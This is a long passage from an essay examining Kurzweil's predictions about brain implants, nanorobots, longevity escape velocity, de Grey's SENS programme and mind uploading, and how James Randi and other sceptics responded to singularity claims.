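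Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that healthy people would gain little from an implant. The eye already sends the brain millions of bits per second, and the bottleneck is how fast the brain can make sense of them. Surgery also carries risks, such as infection and bleeding, that a paralysed patient may reasonably accept but a healthy person probably would not. Kurzweil's proposal avoids the bottleneck because he wants the machine to do some of the thinking. But his version needs a link that passes unfinished thoughts back and forth between neurons and software. The implants in trials in 2026 only turn a person's intention to move or speak into a command or a sentence.

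Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, has gone furthest towards a product. Its device records from flexible threads that a surgical robot inserts into the brain. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a manufacturer needs before it can apply to sell a device. The FDA has not approved the implant itself. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reported that the participants would be people with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) added that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier studies and that the company had not said how large or long the new trial would be.

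Two competitors are at earlier stages. Synchron threads its implant into the brain through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. According to Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026), in June it was still preparing its pivotal trial, with $200 million of new funding. Paradromics (2026) announced in September that the first participant in its early feasibility study, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used its implant to speak in real time. She chose her own words instead of repeating the researchers' sentences, and talked to her grandchildren on the telephone. This account comes from the manufacturer. In October Paradromics said the FDA had lifted a rule limiting the study to people who lived within four hours' drive of a clinic.

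These devices closely resemble the low-bandwidth link that Vinge wanted for stroke patients in 1993. They restore abilities lost to illness or injury, and none of the trials tests whether an implant can make anyone more intelligent. Musk still talks about the larger goal, and *The Merge*, Vance's magazine story about the first Neuralink recipient, Noland Arbaugh, reports that he expects humans and machines to become one. Arbaugh gained the ability to move a cursor by thinking, which matters enormously to a man who cannot use his hands but would add little for someone who can.

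### Nanorobots and the Drexler–Smalley exchange

Kurzweil expected microscopic robots in the bloodstream to kill germs of every kind and take over much of the organs' work. They would monitor the blood and adjust its levels of hormones, nutrients, oxygen and toxins. For example, they could regulate insulin in people with type 1 diabetes, whose pancreas fails to make it. He predicted this for the 2030s and thought people would largely overcome disease and ageing by the end of that decade.

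Such robots would depend on a way to build complicated machines molecule by molecule, in huge numbers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had proposed "assemblers", devices that hold reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel prize for discovering a new form of carbon, said the book had started his own work in nanotechnology, but he concluded that assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article he argued that an assembler's "fingers", being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, he argued, because an atom would bond to the finger and not let go.

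*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters between the two men in the trade magazine of American chemists. Drexler opened by calling Smalley's argument about fingers a straw man, since he had never proposed to grip single atoms. He wrote that enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells, build things precisely without fingers, and that an assembler could too.

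Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but objected that known enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything that water would destroy. Biology produces wood, flesh and bone, but not steel or silicon crystals. An assembler that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered, and Smalley asked Drexler to describe it.

Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computers would control tiny conveyors and positioning arms, which would bring the reacting molecules together in the right place and keep them away from everything else. He calculated that this could drive millions of reactions per second with few errors. As a route to such factories, he suggested first building molecular machines in solution, then using those to make better ones. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together will produce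 a reaction, but usually not the one the chemist wants, because many atoms must move in the right way at once. "Chemistry, like love, is more subtle than that," he wrote. He thought that probably very few reactions would work reliably by pushing.

Each side claimed to have won. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, treated Smalley's remark about enzymes as a concession. The New Atlantis wrote that nobody had managed to sustain a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. Smalley did give up the finger argument as a general proof of impossibility, since every living cell contains machines that build molecules. But ribosomes are evidence only that assembly works in water with biological materials. Drexler based his stronger claim, that dry machines could build almost anything, on calculations. He had no working device, so he could not list reactions it had carried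 out, which would have answered Smalley better than any letter.

Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and predicted that by the 2020s molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and extend life. In 2024 he still predicted that medical nanorobots would come in the following decade. The experimental cell treatment that first reached patients in 2026 carries genes into cells using a particle with viral material attached. This is water-based biological chemistry, which Smalley thought possible.

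### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil planned to use the medicine of the 2000s to stay alive until something better arrived, and then use that to reach the next advance. The essay *Lifetime and world-time in accelerated medicine* describes him taking numerous pills and following a strict preventive regimen for this reason. He called the stages "bridges" in a health book written with the physician Terry Grossman. Drugs and nutrition would carry people to the third bridge, nanorobots, and those would carry them to the fourth, a backup of the mind. The essay points out the risk that the next bridge may not be ready in time.

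If each advance arrives soon enough, a person reaches longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds more than a year of life expectancy for each year that passes. Suppose someone can expect to live another 20 years. Ignoring the small statistical gain from surviving each year, their expected time left changes as follows.

| Added by medicine each year | Time left after 10 years | Time left after 20 years |
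|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 0 years |
| 3 months | 12.5 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 20 years | 20 years |
| 15 months | 22.5 years | 25 years |

*Ethics of a long life* reports that life expectancy at birth in the best-performing countries has risen by roughly three months a year since 1850. If the life expectancy of someone with 20 years left rose at that pace, they would live about 27 more years. If it rose by more than twelve months a year, their expected time left would grow.

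Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist who had taught himself biology and worked as computer support for a genetics laboratory in Cambridge, used death rates to give the idea a more exact form in *Escape Velocity* (de Grey 2004). At the ages when most people die, the risk of dying within a year rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. If a 70-year-old's risk is 2 per cent, it will be 2.2 per cent at 71. But if medicine cuts the risk at every age by about a tenth during that year, the person's risk at 71 will still be 2 per cent.

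De Grey thought the first treatments would not have to be perfect. A therapy that added 30 per cent to a healthy life would give its first users about 20 more years, in which researchers could develop the next one. He inferred that the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

If a 70-year-old's risk of death stayed at 2 per cent a year, they would live another 50 years on average, and their chance of reaching 1,000 would be about one in 145 million. If the risk stayed at a 30-year-old's level, roughly one in a thousand each year, the chance would be better than one in three. Thousand-year lives would therefore require treatments that make old people young again or stop ageing in people who are still young.

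### Kurzweil's promises in 2005, 2009 and 2024

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil promised that people would be able to "live as long as we want". *Machines of Loving Grace* records that in 2009 he also claimed technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. It had not done so when he turned 76 that year. In the 2024 book extract, he wrote instead that "the most diligent and informed people" would reach longevity escape velocity by around 2030.

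Kurzweil's newer claim promises less, since it concerns a threshold that only some people will cross, not a result. When the presenter of Science Friday reminded Kurzweil that he had once imagined people living forever, he replied, "That's not exactly what I'm saying." The date is also less firm than it looks, since he gave a range of 2029 to 2035 in Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*. But he still makes bold predictions. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), the same book suggests that the first person to live to 1,000 may already have been born.

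The word "diligent" makes the forecast hard to test, because anyone who dies in the 2030s could be said not to have been diligent enough. People also cannot observe escape velocity directly in 2030, because remaining life expectancy depends on deaths that have not happened yet. Death rates would offer a fair test. If Kurzweil is right, the risk of death among people in their seventies and eighties with good medical care should stop rising with age during the 2030s.

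Contrary to these promises, gains in life expectancy appear to be slowing. In the leading countries, each year's newborns from 1900 to 1938 could expect to live about 0.46 years longer than those born the year before. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* puts the figure for people born between 1939 and 2000 at about 0.2 years, or 0.32 if future improvements in death rates are twice as large as expected. Most of the earlier gains came from reducing deaths among the young, which are now rare in those countries. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* offers a more hopeful view, noting that life expectancy is still improving in parts of Spain, Italy and Switzerland, and that many experts in the 1960s thought progress was over just before better treatment of heart disease proved them wrong.

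Forecasts of this kind extrapolate from the past, so they cannot rule out a treatment unlike any before it, but they do mean that Kurzweil cannot derive his date from the record of human lifespans. He relies instead on AI to speed up medicine, and expects that by the end of the 2020s computer simulations will produce in hours some of the safety data that now take years of trials.

### De Grey's seven repairs

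De Grey wanted to treat ageing as an engineering problem. He thought that if doctors could repair the damage caused by the body's chemistry before it led to disease, nobody would need to understand fully how that damage arose. He called his programme Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS). Technology Review's *Do You Want to Live Forever?* (2005), a profile by the surgeon Sherwin Nuland, lists seven kinds of damage and the repairs de Grey proposed.

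| Damage | Proposed repair |
|---|---|
| Cells die and the body does not replace them | Growth factors, or transfusions of engineered stem cells |
| Unwanted cells build up, such as surplus fat cells and cells that have stopped dividing | An immune attack, or compounds that make these cells destroy themselves |
| Mutations in chromosomes, which can cause cancer | New stem cells every ten years or so, without the gene for an enzyme that cancers need to keep growing |
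| Mutations in mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy | Copies of 13 mitochondrial genes in the better-protected cell nucleus |
| Junk inside cells | Enzymes from soil bacteria that can digest it |
| Junk outside cells, such as the amyloid found in Alzheimer's disease | A vaccine that prompts immune cells to clear it |
| Chemical links that stiffen proteins in artery walls and elsewhere | Drugs or enzymes that break the links |

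De Grey was sure the list of seven kinds of damage was complete because researchers had found no new kind for about twenty years. Nuland pointed out that scientists had not come close to solving any of the seven problems, and that phrases such as "stimulate the immune system" might be little more than slogans.

De Grey's dates varied with the audience. Nuland's profile reported that he thought success possible in as little as 25 years. In his own 2004 article, he wrote that effective human therapies would probably take at least 25 years and might take 100. He was more confident about mice, giving a high probability that, with perhaps $100 million a year, scientists could within ten years treble the remaining lifespan of mice already two-thirds of the way through their lives. He thought this result would convince the public that ageing was curable and cause "pandemonium". No such mouse was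 produced in those ten years, but the research did not receive $100 million a year either.

### The SENS Challenge

Jason Pontin, the editor of Technology Review, found that biologists criticised SENS to him in private but would not do so in print. He responded in July 2005 with an announcement, reproduced in Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, that offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could convince independent judges that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate". The magazine pledged half of the money. The other half came from the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had founded to promote research against ageing.

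The five judges were the roboticist Rodney Brooks; Craig Venter, who had led a private effort to sequence the human genome; Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft; Anita Goel, the head of a nanotechnology company; and Vikram Kumar, a pathologist who also ran a company. Five entries arrived, and three met the rules. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the entrants replied.

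*Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?*, a blog post by Crabsallover (2010), reproduces the magazine's verdict of July 2006. The judges decided that no entry had met the standard, but agreed that the one by Preston Estep and his colleagues was the most eloquent. They also found that de Grey had not defended SENS convincingly. Myhrvold, writing for all the judges, placed SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas" that people were free to doubt. Brooks thought Estep's team had misunderstood how engineering works.

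The magazine gave its $10,000 to Estep's team, who passed it on to a charity for ageing research. The Methuselah Foundation kept its half. Its director, David Gobel, told Live Science that the critics had lost and should have received nothing, but that the contest had achieved its purpose of getting them to state their objections publicly.

Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, objected that none of the judges was an expert on ageing. He also argued that an untested plan that mixes real science with speculation is extremely difficult to disprove, so his team had instead tried to show that it had the typical features of pseudoscience. All three entrants accused de Grey of misrepresenting research. Estep's example was a study of gene activity in mice, which de Grey had cited as evidence that a certain kind of change slows with age. Estep replied that this was true only of the mutant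 mice, and that in normal mice the change kept increasing. The judges' summary did not address the point, although they could have checked it against the published graphs.

The wording of the challenge largely determined the result. Critics had to prove that an untried plan did not deserve discussion, which is much harder than showing that it probably would not work. If the magazine had asked whether de Grey had shown that SENS was feasible, the same judges would presumably have ruled against him. Myhrvold wrote that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were correct, and Venter wrote that supporters of SENS "have not made a compelling case for it".

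An essay contest such as the SENS Challenge can reveal whether critics have a decisive argument, such as a law of nature that the plan would break, and can prompt silent experts to take a position. It cannot establish whether a treatment works, because that depends on what happens in animals and patients. James Randi's million-dollar prize required the person making a claim to demonstrate it under test. The Methuselah Foundation also ran a contest of that kind, with $3.5 million for scientists who slowed or reversed ageing. Biologists would have learned far more from a long-lived mouse than they did from the SENS Challenge.

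### Ageing research in 2026

De Grey's general approach has become more respectable than it was in 2006. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (García-Barranquero and Pérez-González, 2025) compares his list with the "hallmarks of aging", the framework most researchers in the field now use. In both, ageing results from several connected kinds of cellular damage that medicine might be able to influence. But scientists who use the hallmarks mostly hope to lengthen healthy life, not to abolish ageing, and they demand stronger evidence. A process counts as a hallmark only if making it worse speeds up ageing in experiments and reducing it slows ageing down. The two philosophers note that supporters of SENS tend to blame thin evidence on a lack of money.

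Money is no longer so scarce. National Geographic's *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026) reports that one company, Altos Labs, started in 2022 with $3 billion, thirty times the annual budget de Grey had asked for. The article also describes the first attempt to rejuvenate cells inside a living person. In April 2026 a doctor in California injected a treatment called ER-100 into the eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease that destroys the optic nerve. ER-100 delivers three genes, normally active in embryos, that are meant to return the nerve cells to a younger state without turning them into a different kind of cell. Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, called the trial a landmark.

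By October three people had received the treatment, ER-100. Park (2026) reports in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that Life Biosciences, the company running the trial, told a meeting of eye doctors that it appeared safe. Two of the three showed early signs of better vision. Three patients are too few to establish a benefit, and the trial concerns one nerve, not the ageing of a whole body. ER-100 was also not among de Grey's seven repairs. It acts on how cells switch genes on and off, and Estep's team had criticised de Grey for denying that changes in this switching matter much in ageing.

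The trial's schedule is a problem for Kurzweil's date. The first phase will cover 12 patients and test only whether the treatment is safe. It may last up to five years, so it could end in 2031, after the most diligent people are supposed to have reached escape velocity. Simulations might one day replace such trials, as Kurzweil expects, but the researchers testing ER-100 still have to wait for results from patients.

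Researchers would not have to wait so long if they could measure ageing directly. "Ageing clocks" estimate a person's biological age from chemical signs, such as proteins in the blood. Garth (2026) reports in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* that six of these clocks gave younger readings in a trial of a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. But a drug that improves a sick person's lungs may also make their blood look younger, whether or not it slows ageing. A trial in healthy people would separate the two effects better.

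### Copying the mind

Mind uploading would make the ageing of the body irrelevant. In Kurzweil's version, the digital part of a person's thinking grows until it can model the biological part too. The person can then save a copy of both, without having to scan a whole brain at once. He expected this to become realistic in the mid-2040s. In a press release, the organisers of the 2010 Summit described one speaker, the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, as believing that people were "just ten years away from being able to upload ourselves", but nobody had done so by 2020.

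Brain implants in 2026 record far less than a backup of the mind would require. The Paradromics device records individual neurons to recover the words a person is trying to say. A backup would also need the person's memories, habits and character, including everything they are not thinking about at the time.

Even with better recording, it would remain unclear whether the copy is the same person. If a computer ran a copy of a woman's mind while she was alive, there would be two of them, and the original would not live any longer. *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* suggests that people who want longer lives want to extend the self, meaning a being with its own experiences, projects and relationships, and that a self may not need a biological body. An upload could count as survival on that view, but not if a person is a particular living body. Kurzweil accepts that this is "not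 a scientific question but a philosophical one", so even a perfect upload that said it was the same person would not prove him right.

He also foresaw that a person with copies stored in many places might find it almost impossible to die. If the system let people delete themselves, criminals could trick or force them into doing it, but if it did not, people would lose control over their own existence. Kurzweil was confident that engineers would find adequate safeguards, and compared them to those that have protected nuclear weapons for decades.

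## How James Randi and the sceptics' movement responded

The sceptics' movement grew up around claims that someone could test in an afternoon, such as a dowser's claim that he can find water with a forked stick. Nobody could test Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity that way. Sceptics who took an interest had to judge arguments about the future, often in fields they had not studied, and they reached very different conclusions.

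### A million dollars for a demonstration

Randi was a conjuror from Toronto who made his name as an escape artist. He broke out of 22 jails and once stayed sealed in a steel coffin under water for an hour and 44 minutes. In the 1970s he began pursuing Uri Geller, an Israeli performer who said he could bend spoons with his mind. He did so because two scientists had watched Geller's tricks and, by Randi's account, reported them as real in the journal *Nature*. Randi told Big Think in 2010 that a professional deceiver knows how people can be fooled and, more important, "how they can fool themselves". He disliked the word "debunker" and, according to WBEZ's *The Amazing Randi (just don’t call him a magician)*, preferred "investigator".

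Randi first offered a prize in 1964, after a parapsychologist on a radio panel challenged him to back his claims with money. According to Skeptoid, the prize grew from $1,000 to $100,000, which 2,000 supporters backed by pledging $50 each. In 1996 a donor who had made money in the dot-com boom gave him $1 million. The James Randi Educational Foundation (JREF) then ran the challenge.

According to the foundation, the most important rule in JREF's *Application for Status of Claimant* (2011) was that both sides had to agree in advance on the ability to be tested, the limits of time and place, and what would count as a positive or negative result. Applicants then took a preliminary test, usually near home, and those who passed took a formal test for the money. Under older rules, reproduced in Mega Society's *The Psychic Challenge*, the outcome had to be obvious to any observer, so that nobody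 needed to judge it. The foundation did not accept stories of past successes, and at that time did not want to hear theories about how a power might work.

Randi asked applicants what they could do, under what circumstances and with what accuracy, and many found it hard to be specific. He said that one man with a doctorate, who taught "remote viewing" in California, took four and a half years to answer, and changed his telephone number and email address when the test was about to begin. More than 1,000 people applied, by the foundation's count. Nobody won, and the foundation withdrew the offer in 2015. The Center for Inquiry's *Terms and Conditions 2023* (2023) offered $500,000 on similar conditions.

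Psi Encyclopedia's *The One Million Dollar Paranormal Challenge* records critics' complaint that the odds the foundation demanded were meant to protect its money and were a poor scientific measure. The critics had a point. If 1,000 people each took a test that a lucky guesser would pass one time in 1,000, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them passed by luck. A foundation with a million dollars at stake therefore has to set much longer odds, which a small but real effect might not meet. Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogged for the New England Skeptical Society (NESS), replied in The NESS (2013) that the challenge was meant to show that dramatic abilities "utterly vanish under proper observing conditions", not to test for subtle effects, and that the foundation often set the pass mark far below what the applicant had claimed.

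### How much of this works for a forecast

The foundation's main rule suits forecasts well, because a forecaster can also state what will happen, by when and how anyone will be able to tell, and can agree on these terms with critics before the date arrives. Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023 came fairly close to that standard. But the size of his miss depends on what counts as a calculation, which he could have defined in 2005. Most of his forecasts were looser. The science journalist John Rennie complained in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* that they had so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

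A forecast can come true by luck, just as a psychic's guess can. The 95 dated predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala analysed covered so many different years that a few were bound to be close whenever it arrived. One accurate date is therefore weak evidence for a forecaster's method. Stronger evidence would require a run of accurate predictions, judged on terms fixed beforehand.

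The rest of Randi's method is little use before the predicted date. He could insist that a dowser demonstrate the claimed ability, ignore the theory behind it, and see the result the same day. A forecast made in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045 consists only of theory and past trends, and nobody can show that it has failed until forty years after it was made.

Claims about psychic powers and claims about future machines also differed in how plausible they were before any test. Physics gives no reason to expect telepathy, so when a psychic fails a test, it is sensible to conclude, as most scientists already had, that telepathy isn't real. No known law of nature forbids a machine cleverer than people. That nobody could demonstrate one in 2010 was evidence against anyone who said it already existed, but only weak evidence about what engineers would build by 2045.

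### Randi's talk at the 2010 Summit

The organisers of the 2010 Singularity Summit in San Francisco named Randi alongside Kurzweil at the top of their press release, and he gave the last talk of the event, according to We Blog the World. According to notes by audience members, he used a microphone that turned out to be fake and glasses that turned out to have no lenses, performed a mind-reading trick, and told a story about scientists fooled by a floating matchbox. His announced thesis was that irrationality becomes more dangerous as technology becomes more powerful.

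That thesis does not depend on a singularity. It would hold even if computers stopped improving, as long as people already had technology powerful enough to do great harm. It resembles Bill Joy's worry about self-replicating microbes and machines, but Joy wanted to restrain the research, while Randi was concerned with how people think.

The notes contain no verdict from Randi on whether or when the singularity would happen. The closest evidence is from a blogger called Sam, who attended the Summit and wrote about it for the sceptics' site Skepchick. Sam told a reader that the science and technology had clearly impressed Randi, but that he "stopped short of embracing a singularity". Sam also thought Randi's remarks resembled the conclusion of Sam's own article, "I don't know". This summary comes from one listener who had just reached the same view. It is enough to show that Randi did not endorse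 the idea on stage, but not that he rejected it.

One attendee thought the talk had little to do with the subject of the conference. Another called it the event's sanity check, and regretted that no speaker had opposed the idea of a singularity. Both reactions are reasonable. Self-deception is a serious risk for people who hope that a technology will save their lives, and someone who has spent decades watching people fool themselves is well placed to warn them about it. But to judge whether Kurzweil's curve would continue, the audience also needed a critic who knew about computers or brains.

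Kurzweil, who joined by video, had earlier taken a very different attitude to appearances. Renee Blodgett, reporting on the event for We Blog the World, chose his remark about machines as her favourite line of the day: "If it seems conscious it is conscious." Randi then closed the event with a talk full of things that were not what they seemed. The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil, because nobody has an instrument that detects consciousness, whereas anyone can check whether a microphone works by taking it apart.

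### From "essentially correct" to "crank"

Novella gave one of the movement's friendliest verdicts. In The NESS's *Singularity University* (2009), he applauded the opening of Kurzweil's school because science needs wild ideas as well as strict tests. He compared research to investment, and said that most of the money should go to projects that will probably work, with progressively smaller shares for more speculative ones. He thought Kurzweil was "essentially correct" that computers would eventually out-think people. He took Kurzweil's date to be 2050, and guessed that it might be wrong by a few decades at most.

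Novella based this partly on two simulations. The Blue Brain project had modelled a small column of a rat's brain, with about 10,000 neurons and 30 million connections, and its scientists expected to start simulating a whole brain within a few years. Another team, from IBM and the University of Nevada, had simulated a system as complex as half a mouse brain, with 8 million neurons, at a tenth of normal speed. Novella thought the limits of computing power alone made Blue Brain's schedule too optimistic, and a simple calculation supports his view. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so a similar simulation at full speed would need roughly 125,000 times the computing power of the mouse model. Even if computing power doubled every year, reaching that level would take about 17 years. He saw no fundamental obstacle, but he expected that the first simulated brain would not be precisely human,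 because researchers did not know the connections well enough.

Novella was much harder on Kurzweil's pills. Kurzweil took about 230 supplements in the hope of living longer, and Novella called this Kurzweil's most dubious claim. He found no compelling evidence for the regimen and thought such heavy use probably did more harm than good. Novella was a doctor, and assessing a medical claim about the present was much closer to the movement's usual work than assessing a forecast about machines.

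Sam, the Skepchick blogger, had first heard of the singularity only about a month before the 2010 Summit. Sam pointed out that sceptics usually examine something that has already happened or is happening now, and tried to adapt by listing signs for and against the singularity. The list included the exponential growth of information technology, in which thirty doublings multiply a quantity a billionfold. It also included confident predictions of the end of infectious disease, a cure for Alzheimer's, and fusion power too cheap to meter, none of which had come true. Sam would say that the sun will "probably" rise tomorrow because it has always done so, but answered "I don't know" about the singularity because it had no precedent.

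A list of failed predictions cannot give a probability unless it also counts the ones that came true, and Sam did not count those. One reader added that past failures in medicine and energy are relevant only to when the singularity might come, and that whether it was possible at all was the more fundamental question. Sam's first-hand report may be worth more than the lists. Sam went to San Francisco expecting "cultish fervency" but found that over-enthusiastic people were the exception.

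Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City University of New York and former evolutionary biologist, was the harshest of the sceptics. In April 2011 he asked on his blog, Rationally Speaking, whether Kurzweil was a visionary genius or a pseudoscientific crank, and concluded that he was a crank. Responding to the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that if a singularity is a period of rapid change that transforms human life irreversibly, there have been several already. He saw no sense in which biological evolution had been accelerating for billions of years, or in which technology, which needs designers, continued it. He also rejected Kurzweil's claim that exponential growth is a feature of "any evolutionary process".

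These points weaken the case for treating the law of accelerating returns as a law of nature. They have less bearing on Kurzweil's curve for computers, which he fitted to prices and speeds and which doesn't depend on his claims about evolution. Pigliucci accepted that anyone could plot the speed of microprocessors, but objected that this was only one aspect of technological change.

Pigliucci ended with what he thought might be a "knock down argument". Kurzweil expected intelligence to spread out from Earth until the whole universe "wakes up". Pigliucci asked why, if nothing is special about Earth, some other species had not set this off long ago. He adapted the argument from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who had asked the same question about extraterrestrial visitors, and named his version the "Pigliucci paradox".

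The argument has some force within our galaxy. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a civilisation spreading at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in a million years, and the galaxy is more than 10 billion years old. But the argument counts only against the last stage of Kurzweil's forecast, because machines could overtake people in 2045 and never leave the solar system. The silence could also mean that intelligent species are so rare that no others have had the chance to spread.

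Several of Pigliucci's readers told him he had refuted only Kurzweil. One, who agreed with almost all of the essay, said he had argued against "the silliest person in the room" and asked him to address the intelligence explosion instead. The reader suspected this idea was wrong too but could not find the flaw, because each step seemed to follow. Pigliucci replied that Kurzweil was by far the most visible advocate, with a magazine cover and a documentary, and that he did not see how there could be an intelligence explosion without accelerating change. But Pigliucci had attacked the claim that change has accelerated through history, and an intelligence explosion does not depend on that claim.

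Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, spoke at the next Summit, in New York in October 2011, and described it in his Scientific American column *In the Year 9595*. He thought human-level AI was "centuries away", but by 2026 that forecast looked far too long. His main reason was that scientists understood so little about the brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch had said that researchers could not explain how a roundworm "thinks", although they had a complete wiring diagram of its nervous system, and a human mind is billions of times more complex.

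That argument is strong only if engineers must understand a brain before they can match it, and the column opens with evidence that they might not have to. Earlier that year, IBM's computer Watson had beaten the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, although nobody had worked out how those players' brains did it. Shermer asked Watson's lead designer, David Ferrucci, whether it knew that it had won. "Yes," said Ferrucci, "because I told it." Shermer took Watson's lack of pride as a sign of how far machines had to go. But a machine could do all the intellectual work people can do without feeling anything about it, so his standard differed from the one most forecasters used.

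He also distrusted any prophet who places the greatest event in history within his own lifetime, citing what he called the Copernican principle, that people should assume their own time is not special. Armstrong and Sotala's data later showed almost no such bias in predictions of human-level AI. Even if forecasters were biased, that would be a reason to give their dates less weight, but it would not by itself support a date centuries away.

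Shermer enjoyed the irony of having to speak early because a set of small robots scheduled on stage before him would not work, apparently due to interference from the room's wireless equipment. He closed by joking that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be", although he had just estimated that it was centuries away.

### Why most sceptics left it alone

These were individual opinions, and no sceptics' organisation took up the singularity as a regular subject. Greg Fish, a programmer who had criticised Kurzweil for years on his blog, gave his explanation in *the fuzzy, shapeless future of organized skepticism* on Weird Things. Other sceptics thanked him for his articles and linked to them, but told him the articles were "sort of advanced skepticism" and that they wanted to stay with more common topics. He thought the established groups were comfortable with Bigfoot, flying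 saucers and quack remedies but uneasy with anything that called for a specialist.

One well-known sceptic, who wrote against the belief that the world would end in 2012, told Fish that he had found Kurzweil's ideas much more plausible before reading him. This suggests that a specialist was useful because an expert in one kind of doomsday prediction may be unable to judge another that is supported with graphs of processor speeds. Fish named the radio programme *Skeptically Speaking* as the exception. It gave him half an episode and then brought him back for a two-hour debate with a transhumanist.

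Fish had a grievance, and he admitted that his experience was only one data point. Sceptics were also more interested in the singularity than he suggests. One reader of Sam's article worried about how much sceptics were already discussing the singularity, and complained that D. J. Grothe, then president of Randi's foundation, had declared himself a transhumanist. But another reader recommended Fish's blog as the best criticism available, which supports his claim that the movement had a specialist it could consult and made little use of him.

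The sceptics who did write about the subject mostly wrote about Kurzweil, which did not suit some of his allies. In Weird Things' *the subtle love-hate relationship with ray kurzweil* (2010), Fish reported that Michael Vassar of the Singularity Institute and several other prominent singularitarians and transhumanists kept hinting that people should pay less attention to Kurzweil's proclamations. They offered more cautious estimates. Critics who focused on Kurzweil therefore did not address their position, as Pigliucci's readers had complained.

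### Randi on climate change

In December 2009, eight months before the Summit, Randi showed how badly a general sceptic can go wrong outside his own subject. After many readers asked for his opinion, he wrote a post on his foundation's blog that doubted the scientific consensus on climate change. He called his view an amateur opinion. He wrote that scientists bow to the views of their peers because they want to belong, and he gave weight to the Petition Project, a statement against the consensus that claimed about 32,000 scientists as signatories. He also thought the influences on the climate were so many and so variable that "we simply cannot formulate an equation" to predict it.

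The most detailed reply came from a surgeon who blogged as Orac. In *James Randi, anthropogenic global warming, and skepticism* (2009), on the blog Respectful Insolence, Orac argued that Randi had entered a field where he could not tell a scientific argument from a bad imitation of one, though he did not accuse him of denialism. He thought the petition should have made Randi suspicious, because creationists had collected signatures against Darwin in the same way, mostly from people with titles but no expertise in evolution. Orac then rewrote Randi's sentence about the climate so that it was about living things. The result was the familiar creationist argument that nobody could ever formulate a theory of how life evolved because so many influences act on organisms.

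Fish joined the criticism, pointing out in Weird Things' *global warming, the gift that won’t stop giving* (2009) that the petition asked its signatories to support three assertions, two of which contradicted each other. Randi could have noticed the contradiction without any training in climate science.

The astronomer Phil Plait, a friend of Randi's, wrote to him privately about the petition. Plait reports in *Randi, skepticism, and global warming* that Randi then posted a follow-up, admitting he had not known how dubious the petition was and repeating that he did not deny the warming itself. Plait thought many of the attacks on Randi were unfair, given that he corrected himself within days. The correction was only partial, since Randi still wondered whether anyone could properly attribute the warming to human activity.

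Randi's skill at catching deception did not help him here. He knew how a spoon-bender distracts researchers, but to judge a climate model he needed to know what physicists can calculate despite the climate's complexity, which experience with conjurors does not teach. Quackometer (2009), a blog about quack medicine, used the episode to ask how sceptics can reach sound beliefs about subjects in which they have no training.

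Daniel Loxton, a writer for Skeptic magazine, discussed what lay sceptics could properly say about science in Skepticblog's *What, If Anything, Can Skeptics Say About Science?* (2009). He had once worked as a shepherd, and remembered trainees who looked at sheep for a couple of days and then started arguing with the experienced hands. He thought lay sceptics did the same when they disputed a scientific consensus. He described four cases, in which the sceptic's proper role depended on whether a subject had real experts and whether those experts agreed. Loxton was not writing about the singularity, but the claims made for it fall under all four.

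| Loxton's case | What lay sceptics may do | A matching claim about the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Experts exist and agree | Report what the experts think | Computing has become exponentially cheaper for decades |
| Experts exist and disagree | Report the disagreement without trying to settle it | Human-level AI will arrive by a given date |
| Experts agree but a fringe rejects their view | Take on the fringe, and defer to the experts on the science | Hundreds of supplements will extend a healthy person's life |
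| Enthusiasts exist but no real experts | Do original research | Milestones since the origin of life show that progress is speeding up |

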